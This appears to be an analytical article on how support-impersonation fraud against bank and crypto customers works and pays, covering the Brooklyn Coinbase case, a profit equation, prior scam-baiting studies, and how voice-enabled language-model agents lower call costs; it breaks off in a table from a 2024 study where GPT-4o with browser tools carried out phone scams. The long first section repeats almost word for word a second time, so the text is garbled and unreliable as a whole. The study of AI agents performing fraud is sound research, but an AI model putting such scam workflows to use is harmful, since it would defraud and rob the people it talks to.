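# How language models change the economics of support-impersonation fraud

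## How the fraud works and makes money

In support impersonation fraud, a criminal poses as a company's customer service or security staff to steal from its customers. The company may be a bank, a software firm, a cryptocurrency exchange or the maker of a crypto wallet. The technical-support version, in which a stranger offers to repair a computer that has nothing wrong with it, was almost a decade old when *By Hook or by Crook*, a study of fake support pages in search results, came out in 2017. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) lists $2.1 billion in losses to tech and customer support fraud for 2025, more than for any other crime type except investment fraud and business email compromise.

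The fraud has always needed people to write the messages, answer the phone and keep worried customers talking, and most of those conversations earn nothing. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of that work. How much difference this makes to the criminal depends on how much the work costs when people do it and what share of the income goes on the other steps.

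### The stages of a theft

A Brooklyn case shows nearly every step of the fraud. In December 2025 the Brooklyn District Attorney's Office announced the indictment of Ronald Spektor, 23, for posing as staff of Coinbase, a large American exchange, and stealing from about 100 of its customers (*Brooklyn Man Charged with Stealing nearly $16 Million*, 2025). Spektor pleaded guilty to all 31 counts in September 2026. A judge sentenced him to four to 12 years in prison and ordered him to repay almost $16 million, according to the office's *Brooklyn Man Sentenced to up to 12 Years in Prison* (2026).

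The fraud starts with leads, which are potential victims' contact details and whatever else the criminal knows about them. Some leads are stolen. *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) describes how hackers bribed outsourced support agents and obtained data on more than 69,000 Coinbase customers. Criminals find other leads by watching social media for people who complain about a locked wallet.

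Criminals text, email or call the people on their list, or they wait for customers to come to them. The FBI, in *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025), warned that criminals buy search ads that imitate a bank's own, so that a customer looking for the bank lands on a copy of its site. *By Hook or by Crook* reports an eight-month search for technical-support scams that found more than 9,000 web domains and 3,365 phone numbers, in ordinary search results as well as in ads. Many of the pages looked professional and didn't try to frighten visitors, and these stayed online considerably longer than the pages that did.

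Once a customer is listening, the criminal has to convince them that he works for the company. One of the Brooklyn victims, a man in Pennsylvania, received several texts with login codes that seemed to come from Coinbase and Google. Right afterwards, a caller who said he was "Fred Wilson" from Coinbase security reported a suspicious attempt to move crypto out of the man's account. The texts made both the caller and his story seem genuine.

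In nearly every version of the fraud, the scammer tells the victim that their account is under attack and they must act now. Bank customers may hear a more frightening story. The FBI describes callers who say that someone has used the customer's details to buy firearms, and who then bring in an accomplice posing as a law enforcement officer. A frightened person has less time to hang up and call the real company, which would end the fraud.

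After the theft, the fraudsters cash out, which means moving the stolen money beyond recovery and turning it into spendable funds. Spektor's stolen coins were swapped several times on different exchanges before they reached what prosecutors called "cash-out points". Large portions then went to gambling services and online shops. Prosecutors said he wrote in one message that he had gambled away $6 million in crypto. By the time of the indictment, investigators had seized about $105,000 in cash and $400,000 in crypto, together roughly 3% of what the victims lost.

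The total loss was $15,944,000, or about $160,000 per victim, but individual losses varied widely. A Californian reported losing over $1 million and a Virginian over $900,000, while the man in Pennsylvania lost about $53,000 and a woman in Maryland about $39,000.

### Account takeover and authorised payment

The theft itself takes one of two forms, and the difference lies in who moves the money.

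In account takeover the criminal logs in to the victim's account and moves the money out. The login needs a password and usually a one-time code, a short number that the company sends to the customer's phone as a second check. The code shows only that the person typing it has seen it, so it doesn't protect a customer who reads it out to a criminal. *Indian National Is Sentenced To Prison For $20 Million Dollar Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of North Carolina) describes how one group did this from 2021 onwards. The group built a copy of a Coinbase website. In February 2022 a customer tried to log in there and saw a message that his account was locked, with a number to call. The "representative" who answered persuaded him to give up his code, and the group took more than $240,000 from his real account. Other victims installed remote-desktop software, which let the criminals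 control the victims' computers. Hundreds of people lost more than $20 million in all.

Bank customers lose money in the same way. According to the FBI, the criminal logs in with the customer's details, resets the password so the owner cannot get back in, and wires the money out. The bureau received more than 5,100 complaints about account takeover between January and late November 2025, with losses above $262 million, or roughly $51,000 per complaint. Some of those thefts involved only a fake website, so the total overstates losses to fake support staff.

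In an authorised payment, the victim is deceived into making the transfer personally. The Brooklyn victims did so after a caller told them that a hacker threatened their coins and that they should move them to a new wallet. They believed only they could open the wallet, but Spektor could open it too. *Hackers Impersonate Coinbase User Support To Scam Victims of $4,000,000* (Richardson, 2025) describes a similar scheme, based on claims by the pseudonymous investigator ZachXBT. The group allegedly had victims set up a real Coinbase wallet with a secret recovery phrase that the thieves already held, which suggests how such a wallet can fool a careful person.

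One group can use both forms. In December 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged a 21-year-old whom ZachXBT had accused in that earlier case. *Fake Coinbase Security Alerts* (Stone, 2026) reports the allegation that his group took more than $6 million from over 50 Coinbase customers, about $120,000 each. Some customers moved their crypto to wallets the group controlled, and others typed their account details into imitation websites. No court has ruled on the charges.

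This distinction affects every measure a company might use to stop the theft. In an account takeover, a stranger logs in, perhaps from an unfamiliar device, whereas in an authorised payment the company's own customer logs in with the right password and asks to send their own money.

### Seed phrases and transfers that nobody can reverse

A crypto exchange holds its customers' coins much as a bank holds deposits, and customers access them with a password. Other holders prefer self-custody, which means keeping crypto in a wallet whose secret key only the owner has. The owner receives a seed phrase, a list of words that restores the wallet on any device. Anyone who has the phrase has full control of the coins, because the network checks only for the right key.

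Acharya, Saad and colleagues (2024) explain in *Conning the Crypto Conman* that anyone who knows the key to a self-custody wallet can spend its funds. They also note that no central authority can help an owner recover the wallet, so people who lose access look for help wherever they can find it, including from strangers on social media.

A thief who has a crypto wallet's seed phrase can take over the wallet without going through any company. KrebsOnSecurity (2024), the site of the security journalist Brian Krebs, reported that a man named Tony kept his savings in a Trezor wallet, a device for holding crypto keys. A caller persuaded him that someone had compromised it and that he had to "recover" it by entering his seed phrase on a website that was a copy of Trezor's. Almost immediately, he lost the money he had set aside for his retirement and his children's college. He said he had once known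 the safety rules well but had drifted away from them as his life got busier.

A bank customer in Tony's place would have had some chance of getting the money back. The FBI advises victims of account takeover to ask their bank immediately to recall or reverse the transfer, which can reduce or eliminate the loss. To prevent this, criminals wire the money on to other accounts they control, many of them linked to crypto wallets, which makes it hard to trace. Bank fraud of this sort therefore often ends in crypto. A thief who steals crypto from the start can skip the transfers that banks sometimes stop.

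Crypto holders are attractive targets because one person may hold a large sum that a thief can take in a single transfer, and because the thief keeps more of what he steals.

### The profit equation

Both reasons have a place in a simple account of the fraud as a business. Suppose a criminal contacts N people, at a cost of a each. A share e of them engage, meaning that they answer and start to talk, and each conversation costs h. A share s of the engaged people pay, they lose V on average, and the criminal keeps a share k of that after laundering. F stands for fixed costs, which stay the same however many people the criminal contacts. Then:

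profit = N × [e × (s × k × V − h) − a] − F

The product s × k × V is the yield per conversation, the average money the criminal keeps for each engaged person. The yield counts everybody who talks, including the great majority who never pay. Leaving F aside, the criminal covers his costs when the square bracket equals zero, that is, when e × (yield − h) = a. Dividing by e and moving h across gives the break-even yield:

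break-even yield = a/e + h

The term a/e is the cost of finding one person willing to talk. If each contact costs 20 cents and one in 20 leads to a conversation, the criminal spends $4 on contacts for each conversation, then has to pay for the conversation itself.

An invented example makes the sizes easier to see. None of the following figures comes from a real operation.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
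|---|---|---|
| N | people contacted | 10,000 |
| a | cost per contact | $0.20 |
| e | share of contacted people who engage | 5% |
| h | cost of one conversation (half an hour at $10 an hour) | $5 |
| s | share of engaged people who pay | 1% |
| V | average loss of those who pay | $2,000 |
| k | share the criminal keeps | 60% |

Contacting 10,000 people costs $2,000. Five hundred of them engage, and talking to them costs $2,500. Five pay a total of $10,000. The criminal keeps $6,000 of that, for a profit of $1,500. The yield per conversation is 1% × 60% × $2,000 = $12. The break-even yield is $9, which covers $4 for the initial contacts and $5 for the conversation itself.

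Conversation is the largest cost, at $2,500 out of $4,500, and nearly all of it is spent on the 495 people who never pay. The margin is also thin. If four people pay instead of five, the profit drops to $300, and if three pay, the criminal loses $900. If engagement is 2% instead of 5% and everything else stays the same, the campaign loses $600.

The $10 hourly wage is a round number, but a plausible one. A source told Weiss and Roberts that workers at TaskUs, the outsourcing firm that employed some of the bribed agents, earn $500 to $700 a month in India, or roughly $3 to $4 an hour for full-time work. Another told them that the callers who targeted Coinbase customers spoke unaccented North American English. Such callers presumably want more than the TaskUs workers earn.

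The assumption of one worker per conversation may also be too low. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) described a live scam call with four roles: the caller, who speaks to the target; an operator, who moves the target from one fake web page to the next; a drainer, who logs in to the account and empties it; and the owner of the fake web pages, who often listens in. If all four were paid $10 an hour for the half hour, h would be $20 and the break-even yield $24, twice what the invented campaign earns. To break even, a crew of that size would need richer victims or a much better success rate.

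Many crews do not pay wages. One of the purported Coinbase hackers told Weiss and Roberts that separate groups handled the data and the calls and agreed to split the proceeds. In the equation, such a split lowers k instead of raising h. It also changes the risk, because a partner on a share is paid nothing when the target hangs up. At the other extreme, some operations have offices and payrolls. Finance Magnates' *The $245 Million Phone Call* cites a 2026 study of Ukrainian scam call centres by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, which lists IT teams, HR, trainers, finance staff and administrators as well as callers. Much of their cost is F, which a criminal can cover only by running very many conversations.

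With V at the Brooklyn average of $160,000 and everything else in the example unchanged, the yield per conversation is about $960, and one payer in some 10,600 conversations would cover the costs. The real margins were surely smaller, because a list of people known to hold a lot of crypto costs more than 20 cents a name. Nobody outside the scheme knows how many calls ended with nothing. But a yield of $960 instead of $9 could cover a good deal of extra cost, which explains why a few people would spend their evenings phoning Coinbase customers.

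The equation omits the risk of prison. It treats s and V as independent, although people with more to lose may be more careful, or more easily frightened. It also puts no limit on N, although good leads run out.

### What researchers measured before voice models

Two groups of researchers have posed as victims and recorded some of these quantities directly. Both did so when human scammers still handled nearly all the conversations, so their results are best treated as historical data.

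For *Dial One for Scam* (2016), Miramirkhani, Starov and Nikiforakis ran a program for 36 weeks from September 2015. It visited misspelt web addresses and ad-funded short links, recorded where they led, and found 8,698 domains with fake virus warnings urging visitors to call one of 1,581 phone numbers. The researchers then called 60 of the scammers, posed as users with no technical knowledge, and gave them remote access to a disposable virtual machine.

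The scammers talked for an average of 17 minutes before naming a price, and the price had no clear relation to the length of the call. The support packages they offered averaged $290.90. The researchers never paid, for ethical reasons, so the 17 minutes exclude the time needed to collect payment. At $10 an hour, 17 minutes of labor costs $2.83, so one sale would pay for about a hundred such calls. Most of the scammers probably paid less than $10 an hour, since 85% of the 41 whose internet addresses the team could recover were in India.

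To estimate the size of the call centres, Miramirkhani and colleagues had 20 volunteers dial the same number at once and counted how many reached a person within 90 seconds. Across ten numbers, an average of 11 callers got through, with a range of five to 19. With only 20 callers, the method could not have shown that a centre was much larger.

Their estimate of income is weaker. Badly configured servers let them count visitors from about 1.69 million internet addresses to 142 of the scam domains over two months. They assumed that 2% of the visitors paid, a rate borrowed from an earlier study of fake antivirus software, and arrived at more than $9.7 million. The total is proportional to that rate, so at 0.2% it would be under $1 million. The 2% corresponds to e × s in the equation because it combines the share of visitors who call with the share of callers who pay, and neither share is known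 separately.

To study the crypto version of this fraud, Acharya and colleagues posted about 25,000 automated tweets between October 2022 and January 2023 in which supposed wallet owners asked for help. In all, 9,149 scam accounts responded, and nearly four in five of the tweets drew at least one reply from them. In a two-day trial beforehand, scammers took roughly 10 to 15 minutes to reply. About a third of the replies repeated the text of another, so the researchers suspected that the scammers were using scripts. Part of the first contact was therefore probably automated already, and each reply probably cost close to nothing.

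The scammers quickly moved the conversation off Twitter to email, Instagram, Telegram or a web form. Some then asked for the wallet's seed phrase or private key, while others asked for a fee to "recover" the wallet. On Instagram, the fee ranged from $150 to $2,550, with a median of $725. To test the first group, the team created 100 wallets, put $1.26 into each and gave the scammers the secrets. The scammers emptied 35 of them. The share would probably be higher for wallets holding more money, because nine of the scammers wrote back to ask for a larger balance first, between $500 and $3,500.

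The payments the team could trace were small. Five of the Ethereum addresses that scammers had given out received about $36,000 in 80 transfers, an average of $450 each. Bitcoin addresses received about $1.1 million in 3,234 transfers, though some of those may have been unrelated to fake support. PayPal told the researchers that it had already restricted 97% of the accounts they reported. A business that earns a few hundred dollars from each payer has to use its callers' time sparingly, which the Brooklyn operation did not have to do.

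### Why costly conversations make scammers choosy

In 2012, Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, turned this need to economise into a general argument. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, he set out to explain why fraudsters who promise a share of a West African fortune still say they are from Nigeria, when that is the best-known sign of the fraud. Herley argues that the scammer has to sort the few people who will pay if he works on them from everyone else, who will waste his time. Each time the scammer works on a person who never pays, he has made a false positive, as a medical test does when it flags a healthy patient.

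The scammer can be more selective, but then he also passes over some people who would have paid. This trade-off gets worse as the density of victims, the share of viable targets in the population, falls. When victims are rare, nearly everyone he picks is a false positive unless his selection is extremely strict, and strict selection excludes most of the few victims there are. Herley calculates that a tenfold fall in density can cut the number of victims found by a factor of 1,000, with a factor of 10 from there being fewer victims and a factor of 100 from the stricter selection. A scammer also learns to recognise victims only by finding many of them, which is hard to do before he can recognise them.

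An absurd story avoids this problem because people who know the trick delete the email, and those who answer are unusually likely to pay. In the equation, the scammer accepts a lower e in exchange for a higher s.

In the invented campaign, suppose a cruder first message cuts engagement from 5% to 1% but keeps all five of the people who would have paid. The criminal now holds 100 conversations instead of 500, which cuts their cost from $2,500 to $500 and raises his profit from $1,500 to $3,500. If the cruder message scares off one of the five, he still makes $2,300. If it scares off two, he makes less than he did before.

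Support impersonators seem not to fit Herley's model, in which scammers tell implausible stories so that only the most gullible people reply. They copy the company's website, codes and manner as closely as they can, and a story about a hacked account doesn't sound absurd. I would not count this against the model, though, because the scam can filter out skeptical people at another point.

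## How the fraud works and makes money

In support impersonation, a criminal poses as a company's customer service or security staff to steal from its customers. The company may be a bank, a software firm, a cryptocurrency exchange or the maker of a crypto wallet. The technical-support version, in which a stranger offers to repair a working computer, was already almost a decade old when *By Hook or by Crook*, a study of fake support pages in search results, came out in 2017. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded $2.1 billion in losses to tech and customer support fraud in 2025, the third-highest total of any crime type, after investment fraud and business email compromise.

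The fraud has always needed people to write the messages, answer the phone and keep worried customers talking, and most of those conversations earn nothing. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of that work. How much this matters to the criminal depends on how much the work costs when people do it and how much of the income goes to the other steps.

### The stages of a theft

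A Brooklyn case includes nearly every step of the fraud. In December 2025 the Brooklyn District Attorney's Office announced the indictment of Ronald Spektor, 23, for stealing from about 100 customers of Coinbase, a large American cryptocurrency exchange, while posing as its staff (*Brooklyn Man Charged with Stealing nearly $16 Million*, 2025). Spektor pleaded guilty to all 31 counts in September 2026. A judge then sentenced him to four to 12 years in prison and ordered him to repay almost $16 million (*Brooklyn Man Sentenced to up to 12 Years in Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had asked for seven to 21 years.

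The fraud starts with leads, which are potential victims' contact details and whatever else the criminal knows about them. Some leads are stolen. *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) describes how hackers bribed outsourced support agents and obtained data on more than 69,000 Coinbase customers. Criminals find other leads by watching social media for people who complain about a locked wallet.

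Criminals text, email or call the people on their list, or wait for customers to come to them. The FBI warned in *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) that criminals buy search ads that imitate a bank's own, so that a customer looking for the bank lands on a copy of its site. *By Hook or by Crook* describes an eight-month search for technical-support scams that found more than 9,000 web domains and 3,365 phone numbers, in ordinary search results as well as in ads. Many of the pages looked professional and did not try to frighten visitors, and these stayed online considerably longer than the pages that did.

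Once a customer is listening, the criminal has to convince them that he works for the company. One of the Brooklyn victims, a man in Pennsylvania, received several texts with login codes that seemed to come from Coinbase and Google. Right afterwards, a caller claiming to be "Fred Wilson" from Coinbase security reported a suspicious attempt to move crypto out of the man's account. The texts made the caller seem genuine and his story seem true.

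In nearly every version of the fraud, the fraudster tells the victim that their account is under attack and that they must act now. The story can be harsher for bank customers. The FBI describes callers who claim that someone has used the customer's details to buy firearms, and who then bring in an accomplice posing as a law enforcement officer. A frightened person is less likely to hang up and call the real company, which would end the fraud.

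After the theft, the fraudsters cash out, which means moving the stolen money beyond recovery and turning it into funds they can spend. The stolen coins in Spektor's case were swapped several times on different exchanges before reaching what prosecutors called "cash-out points". Large portions then went to gambling services and online shops. Prosecutors said he wrote in one message that he had lost $6 million in crypto by gambling. By the time of the indictment, investigators had seized about $105,000 in cash and $400,000 in crypto, together about 3% of what the victims lost.

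The victims lost $15,944,000 in total, an average of about $160,000 each, but individual losses varied widely. A Californian reported losing over $1 million and a Virginian over $900,000, while the man in Pennsylvania lost about $53,000 and a woman in Maryland about $39,000.

### Account takeover and authorised payment

The theft itself takes one of two forms, and the difference lies in who moves the money.

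In account takeover, the criminal logs in to the victim's account and moves the money out. The login needs a password and usually a one-time code, a short number that the company sends to the customer's phone as a second check. Anyone who has seen the code can use it, so it doesn't protect a customer who reads it out to a caller. *Indian National Is Sentenced To Prison For $20 Million Dollar Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of North Carolina, describes how one group did this from 2021 onwards. The group built a copy of a Coinbase website. In February 2022 a customer tried to log in there and saw a notice that his account was locked, with a number to call. The fake representative who answered persuaded him to reveal his code, and the group took more than $240,000 from his real account. Other victims let the fake staff run remote-desktop software, which gave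 the criminals control of the victims' computers. Hundreds of people lost more than $20 million in all.

Bank customers lose money in the same way. According to the FBI, the criminal logs in with the customer's details, resets the password, which locks the customer out, and wires the money out. The bureau received more than 5,100 complaints about account takeover between January and late November 2025, with losses above $262 million, or roughly $51,000 per complaint. These totals may include thefts that involved only a fake website and no conversation with a fake support agent.

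In an authorised payment, the victim is deceived into making the transfer personally. The Brooklyn victims did so after a caller told them that a hacker threatened their coins and that they should move them to a new wallet. They believed only they could open it, but Spektor could too. *Hackers Impersonate Coinbase User Support To Scam Victims of $4,000,000* (Richardson, 2025) describes a similar scheme that suggests how such a wallet can fool a careful person. Citing the pseudonymous investigator ZachXBT, it reports that the group allegedly had victims set up a Coinbase wallet with a secret recovery phrase that the thieves already held.

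One gang can use both forms. In December 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged a 21-year-old whom ZachXBT had accused in that earlier case. His group allegedly took more than $6 million from over 50 Coinbase customers, about $120,000 each (Stone, 2026, *Fake Coinbase Security Alerts*). Some customers allegedly moved their crypto to wallets the group controlled, and others typed their account details into imitation websites. No court has yet ruled on the charges.

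Any measure a company might take to stop the theft depends on whether the fraudster takes over the account or persuades the customer to make the payment. In an account takeover, a stranger logs in, perhaps from an unfamiliar device. When the customer authorises the payment, the company sees a real customer using the right password to send their own money.

### Seed phrases and transfers that nobody can reverse

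People who leave coins on an exchange are in much the same position as bank depositors, since the company holds the assets and the customer reaches them with a password. Other holders prefer self-custody, which means keeping crypto in a wallet whose secret key only they have. The owner receives a seed phrase, a list of words that restores the wallet and its key on any device. Anyone who has the phrase controls the coins, because the network accepts any transfer signed with the right key.

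*Conning the Crypto Conman* (Acharya, Saad et al., 2024) describes cryptocurrencies as a "knowledge-to-money" transfer, meaning that whoever knows the private key can spend the funds. The paper adds that because no central authority can help owners recover a self-custody wallet, people who lose access look for help wherever they can find it, including from strangers on social media.

A thief who has a victim's seed phrase can take over the crypto wallet without going through a company. KrebsOnSecurity (2024), the site of security journalist Brian Krebs, described a man named Tony who kept his savings in a Trezor wallet, a device for holding crypto keys. A caller persuaded him that someone had compromised the wallet and that he had to "recover" it by entering his seed phrase on a website that imitated Trezor's. Almost immediately, he lost his savings for retirement and his children's college.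 He said he had once followed bitcoin's security rules closely but had drifted away from them as his life changed.

A bank customer in Tony's place would have had some chance of getting the money back. The FBI advises victims of account takeover to ask their bank immediately for a recall or reversal of the transfer, which may reduce or eliminate the loss. Criminals make the money hard to trace by wiring it on to other accounts they control, many of which are linked to crypto wallets, so this kind of bank fraud often ends in crypto. A thief who steals crypto directly can skip the bank transfers, where banks sometimes catch the money.

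Crypto holders are attractive targets because one person may keep a large sum that can be stolen in a single transfer, and because the thief keeps more of what he takes.

### The profit equation

Both reasons have a place in a simple account of the fraud as a business. Suppose a criminal contacts N people, at a cost of a each. A share e of them engage, meaning that they answer and start to talk, and each conversation costs h. A share s of the engaged people pay, they lose V on average, and the criminal keeps a share k of that after laundering. F stands for fixed costs, which stay the same however many people the criminal contacts. Then:

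profit = N × [e × (s × k × V − h) − a] − F

The product s × k × V is the yield per conversation, the average money the criminal keeps for each engaged person. The yield counts everybody who talks, including the great majority who never pay. Leaving F aside, the criminal covers his costs when the square bracket equals zero, that is, when e × (yield − h) = a. Dividing by e and moving h across gives the break-even yield:

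break-even yield = a/e + h

The cost per contact divided by the share of contacts who engage, a/e, is the average cost of finding one person willing to talk. If each contact costs 20 cents and one in 20 engages, starting a conversation costs $4 on average. The criminal then pays separately for the conversation itself.

An invented example makes the sizes easier to see. None of the following figures comes from a real operation.

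| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| N | people contacted | 10,000 |
| a | cost per contact | $0.20 |
| e | share of contacted people who engage | 5% |
| h | cost of one conversation (half an hour at $10 an hour) | $5 |
| s | share of engaged people who pay | 1% |
| V | average loss of those who pay | $2,000 |
| k | share the criminal keeps | 60% |

Contacting 10,000 people costs $2,000. Five hundred of them engage, and talking to them costs another $2,500. Five pay, losing $10,000 in total. The criminal keeps $6,000 of that and makes a profit of $1,500. The yield per conversation is $12 (1% × 60% × $2,000), and the break-even yield is $9 ($4 for contact and $5 for talking).

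Conversation is the largest cost here, at $2,500 of the $4,500 total, and nearly all of it is spent on the 495 people who never pay. The margin is also thin. If four people pay instead of five, the profit drops to $300, and if three pay, the criminal loses $900. If engagement is 2% instead of 5% and everything else stays the same, the campaign loses $600.

The wage of $10 an hour is a round but plausible figure. A source told Weiss and Roberts that TaskUs, an outsourcing firm that had supplied Coinbase with support agents, pays its workers in India $500 to $700 a month, or roughly $3 to $4 an hour for full-time work. Another told them that the callers who targeted Coinbase customers spoke unaccented North American English, and such callers presumably expect higher pay.

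One caller per conversation may also be too few. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) described scam calls with four roles: the caller, who speaks to the target; an operator, who moves the target from one fake web page to the next; a drainer, who logs in to the account and empties it; and the owner of the fake web pages, who often listens in. If all four were each paid $10 an hour for the half hour, h would be $20 and the break-even yield $24, twice what the invented campaign earns. A crew that size needs richer victims or a much better success rate to break even.

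Some crews do not pay wages. A self-described member of the group behind the Coinbase theft told Weiss and Roberts that separate groups handled the data and the calls and agreed to split the proceeds. In the equation, such a split lowers k instead of raising h. It also changes the risk, because a partner working for a share costs nothing when the target hangs up. Other operations have offices and payrolls. Finance Magnates' *The $245 Million Phone Call* cites a 2026 study of Ukrainian scam call centres by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, which lists IT teams, HR, trainers, finance staff and administrators beside the people on the phones. Much of the cost of these operations is part of F, and a criminal can cover it only by running a great many conversations.

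If V is $160,000, the Brooklyn average, and everything else in the example stays the same, the yield per conversation is about $960. One payer in 10,000 conversations would cover the costs. The real margins were probably smaller, because a list of people known to hold a lot of crypto likely costs more than 20 cents a name, and the prosecutors' announcement of the charges doesn't include the number of failed calls. But the gap between $9 and $960 leaves room for much higher costs, and it explains why a small crew would go to such trouble to target Coinbase customers.

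The equation leaves out the risk of prison. It treats s and V as independent, although people with more to lose may be more careful or easier to frighten. It also sets no limit on N, but good leads run out.

### What researchers measured with human scammers

Two groups of researchers have posed as victims and recorded some of these quantities directly. Human scammers still handled nearly all the conversations at the time, so the results describe how the fraud used to work more than how it works now.

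For *Dial One for Scam* (2016), Miramirkhani, Starov and Nikiforakis ran a program for 36 weeks from September 2015 that visited misspelt web addresses and ad-funded short links and recorded where they led. It found 8,698 domains with fake virus warnings and 1,581 phone numbers on them for visitors to call. The researchers then called 60 of the scammers, posed as computer users with no technical knowledge, and gave them access to a disposable virtual machine.

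The scammers talked for an average of 17 minutes before naming a price, and the price had no clear relation to the length of the call. The average price across all support packages was $290.90. The researchers never paid, mainly for ethical reasons, so the 17 minutes don't include the time needed to collect the money. At $10 an hour, 17 minutes of labor costs $2.83, so one sale would pay for about a hundred such calls. Most of the scammers probably earned far less than $10 an hour, since 85% of the 41 whose internet addresses the team could recover were in India.

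Miramirkhani and colleagues estimated the size of the call centres by having 20 volunteers dial the same number at the same moment and counting how many reached a person within 90 seconds. Across ten numbers, an average of 11 volunteers got through, with a range of 5 to 19. Because only 20 people called at once, the method could not have measured the size of a much larger centre.

Their estimate of income is weaker. Badly configured servers let them count about 1.69 million internet addresses visiting 142 of the scam domains in two months. They assumed that 2% of the visitors paid, a rate borrowed from an earlier study of fake antivirus software, and arrived at more than $9.7 million. The total is proportional to that rate, so at 0.2% it would be under $1 million. The 2% corresponds to e × s in the equation because it covers both the step from the web page to the phone and the step from the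 phone to the payment, which the researchers had no way to separate.

To study the crypto version of this fraud, Acharya and colleagues posted about 25,000 automated tweets between October 2022 and January 2023, posing as wallet owners who needed help. Nearly four in five tweets drew a reply from at least one scam account, and 9,149 such accounts responded in all. In an earlier two-day trial, the scammers took roughly 10 to 15 minutes to reply. About a third of the replies repeated the text of another, and the researchers suspected scripts. Part of the first contact was therefore probably automated already, with each reply costing the scammers close to nothing.

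The scammers quickly moved the conversation off Twitter to email, Instagram, Telegram or a web form. Some wanted the seed phrase or private key, while others asked for a fee to "recover" the wallet. On Instagram the fee ranged from $150 to $2,550, with a median of $725. The team created 100 wallets, put $1.26 in each and gave scammers the seed phrases or private keys. Thieves emptied 35 of them. The share would probably be higher for wallets holding more money, because nine of the scammers wrote back to ask for a larger balance, between $500 and $3,500.

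The payments the team could trace were small. Five of the Ethereum addresses that scammers had given out received about $36,000 in 80 transfers, an average of $450 per transfer. Bitcoin addresses received about $1.1 million in 3,234 transfers, though some of those may have been unrelated to fake support. PayPal told the researchers that it had already restricted 97% of the accounts they reported. A business that earns a few hundred dollars from each payer has to limit the time its callers spend on each target, which the Brooklyn operation did not have to do.

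### Why costly conversations make scammers choosy

Cormac Herley's 2012 paper *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* makes a general argument about this need to economise. Herley, a Microsoft researcher, asks why fraudsters who promise a share of a West African fortune tell a story that most people find comical. In his account, the scammer has to separate the few viable targets, who will pay if he works on them, from everyone else, who will waste his time. Each person he works on who never pays is a false positive, like a healthy patient flagged by a medical test.

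The scammer can be more selective, but then he also passes over some people who would have paid. This trade-off gets worse as the density of victims, the share of viable targets in the population, falls. When victims are rare, nearly everyone he picks is a false positive unless his selection is extremely strict, and strict selection misses most of the few victims there are. Herley calculates that a tenfold fall in density can cut the number of victims found by a factor of 1,000. A factor of 10 comes from there being fewer victims, and a further factor of 100 from the stricter selection. Low density also makes it harder for a scammer to learn to recognise victims, because he can learn this only by finding many of them.

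An absurd story gets around the problem because the targets select themselves. Most people delete the email, which lowers e in the equation, but those who answer are unusually likely to pay, which raises s.

Suppose a cruder first message in the invented campaign cuts engagement from 5% to 1% but keeps all five of the people who would have paid. The criminal then holds 100 conversations instead of 500, which cuts their cost from $2,500 to $500 and raises his profit from $1,500 to $3,500. If the message scares off one of the five, he still makes $2,300, but if it scares off two, he makes less than he did with the original message.

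Unlike the scammers in Herley's model, who tell implausible stories to screen out skeptics, support impersonators try to be convincing. They copy the company's website, codes and manner as closely as they can, and a story about a hacked account is plausible. This need not contradict the model, because the screening can happen in other ways. People who call the number on a fake virus warning already believe the warning. People who ask for help with a crypto wallet on Twitter reveal that they have one and are having trouble with it. A stolen customer list also helps scammers choose likely victims before calling anyone.

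The call centres also screened out unlikely payers during the conversation, at least some of the time. In their last ten calls, Miramirkhani and colleagues waited until the scammer had named a price, then said they did not believe the scammer's claims. In six calls the scammer stayed polite and kept arguing. In the other four the scammer turned rude and soon ended the call, which makes sense if other victims are waiting.

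How much sorting is worthwhile depends on h, the cost of a conversation. In the invented campaign, the crude message saves the criminal 400 conversations, or $2,000 at $5 each. If a conversation cost 50 cents, the message would save only $200, and scaring off a single payer would lose him $1,200, six times the saving.

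## What a conversation costs when a model holds it

The invented campaign spent $5 on labor for each phone conversation. A ten-minute call with OpenAI's current voice model costs 50 cents. The real saving is harder to work out, partly because some criminal workers cost much less than $10 an hour and software can take over jobs besides talking.

### How a voice agent runs a call

A voice agent is a language model that can hold a spoken phone call and operate software during it. In the traditional design, one model turns the other person's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a third model reads the reply aloud. The language model works from written instructions, which set out its role and goal, and from a transcript that grows with every exchange. Ordinary call-centre software connects these models to the phone network.

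Each handoff in the chain adds delay, and a person who interrupts or pauses to think can throw the system off. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Live-1 to developers. It is a single model that listens while it speaks. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), a language-tutoring company that tried it cut interruptions of its learners by almost 80%.

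The agent operates software through tools, which are commands the developer lists for the model, such as opening a web page or filling in a field. When the model outputs a command, the surrounding program runs it and returns the result as text. A legitimate customer service agent uses tools to look up an order or change a booking. A criminal's agent with a web browser can type a password into a login page seconds after the victim reads it out. GPT-Live-1 passes this work to a second "backend" model so the conversation can continue in the meantime.

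### The first test, in 2024

Fang, Bowman and Kang tested whether a voice-enabled AI agent could carry out the steps of a phone fraud (*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, 2024). They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o five browser tools, along with short instructions for each fraud. The whole program was 1,051 lines of code, mostly to handle the audio connection.

The researchers chose five frauds and ran each five times. One researcher played a victim who believed the story and gave the agent whatever it asked for. A run counted as a success only if the agent reached its goal on the real website, so in the bank fraud the agent had to move money out of a real Bank of America account.

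| Fraud | Successes in five runs | Actions | Call length | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto transfer | 2 | 16 | 122 seconds | $0.12 |
| Stealing a Gmail login | 3 | 5 | 112 seconds | $0.28 |
| Stealing an Instagram login | 2 | 4 | 77 seconds | $0.19 |
| Bank transfer | 1 | 26 | 183 seconds | $2.51 |
| Gift card, posing as the tax office | 1 | 13 | 86 seconds | $0.17 |

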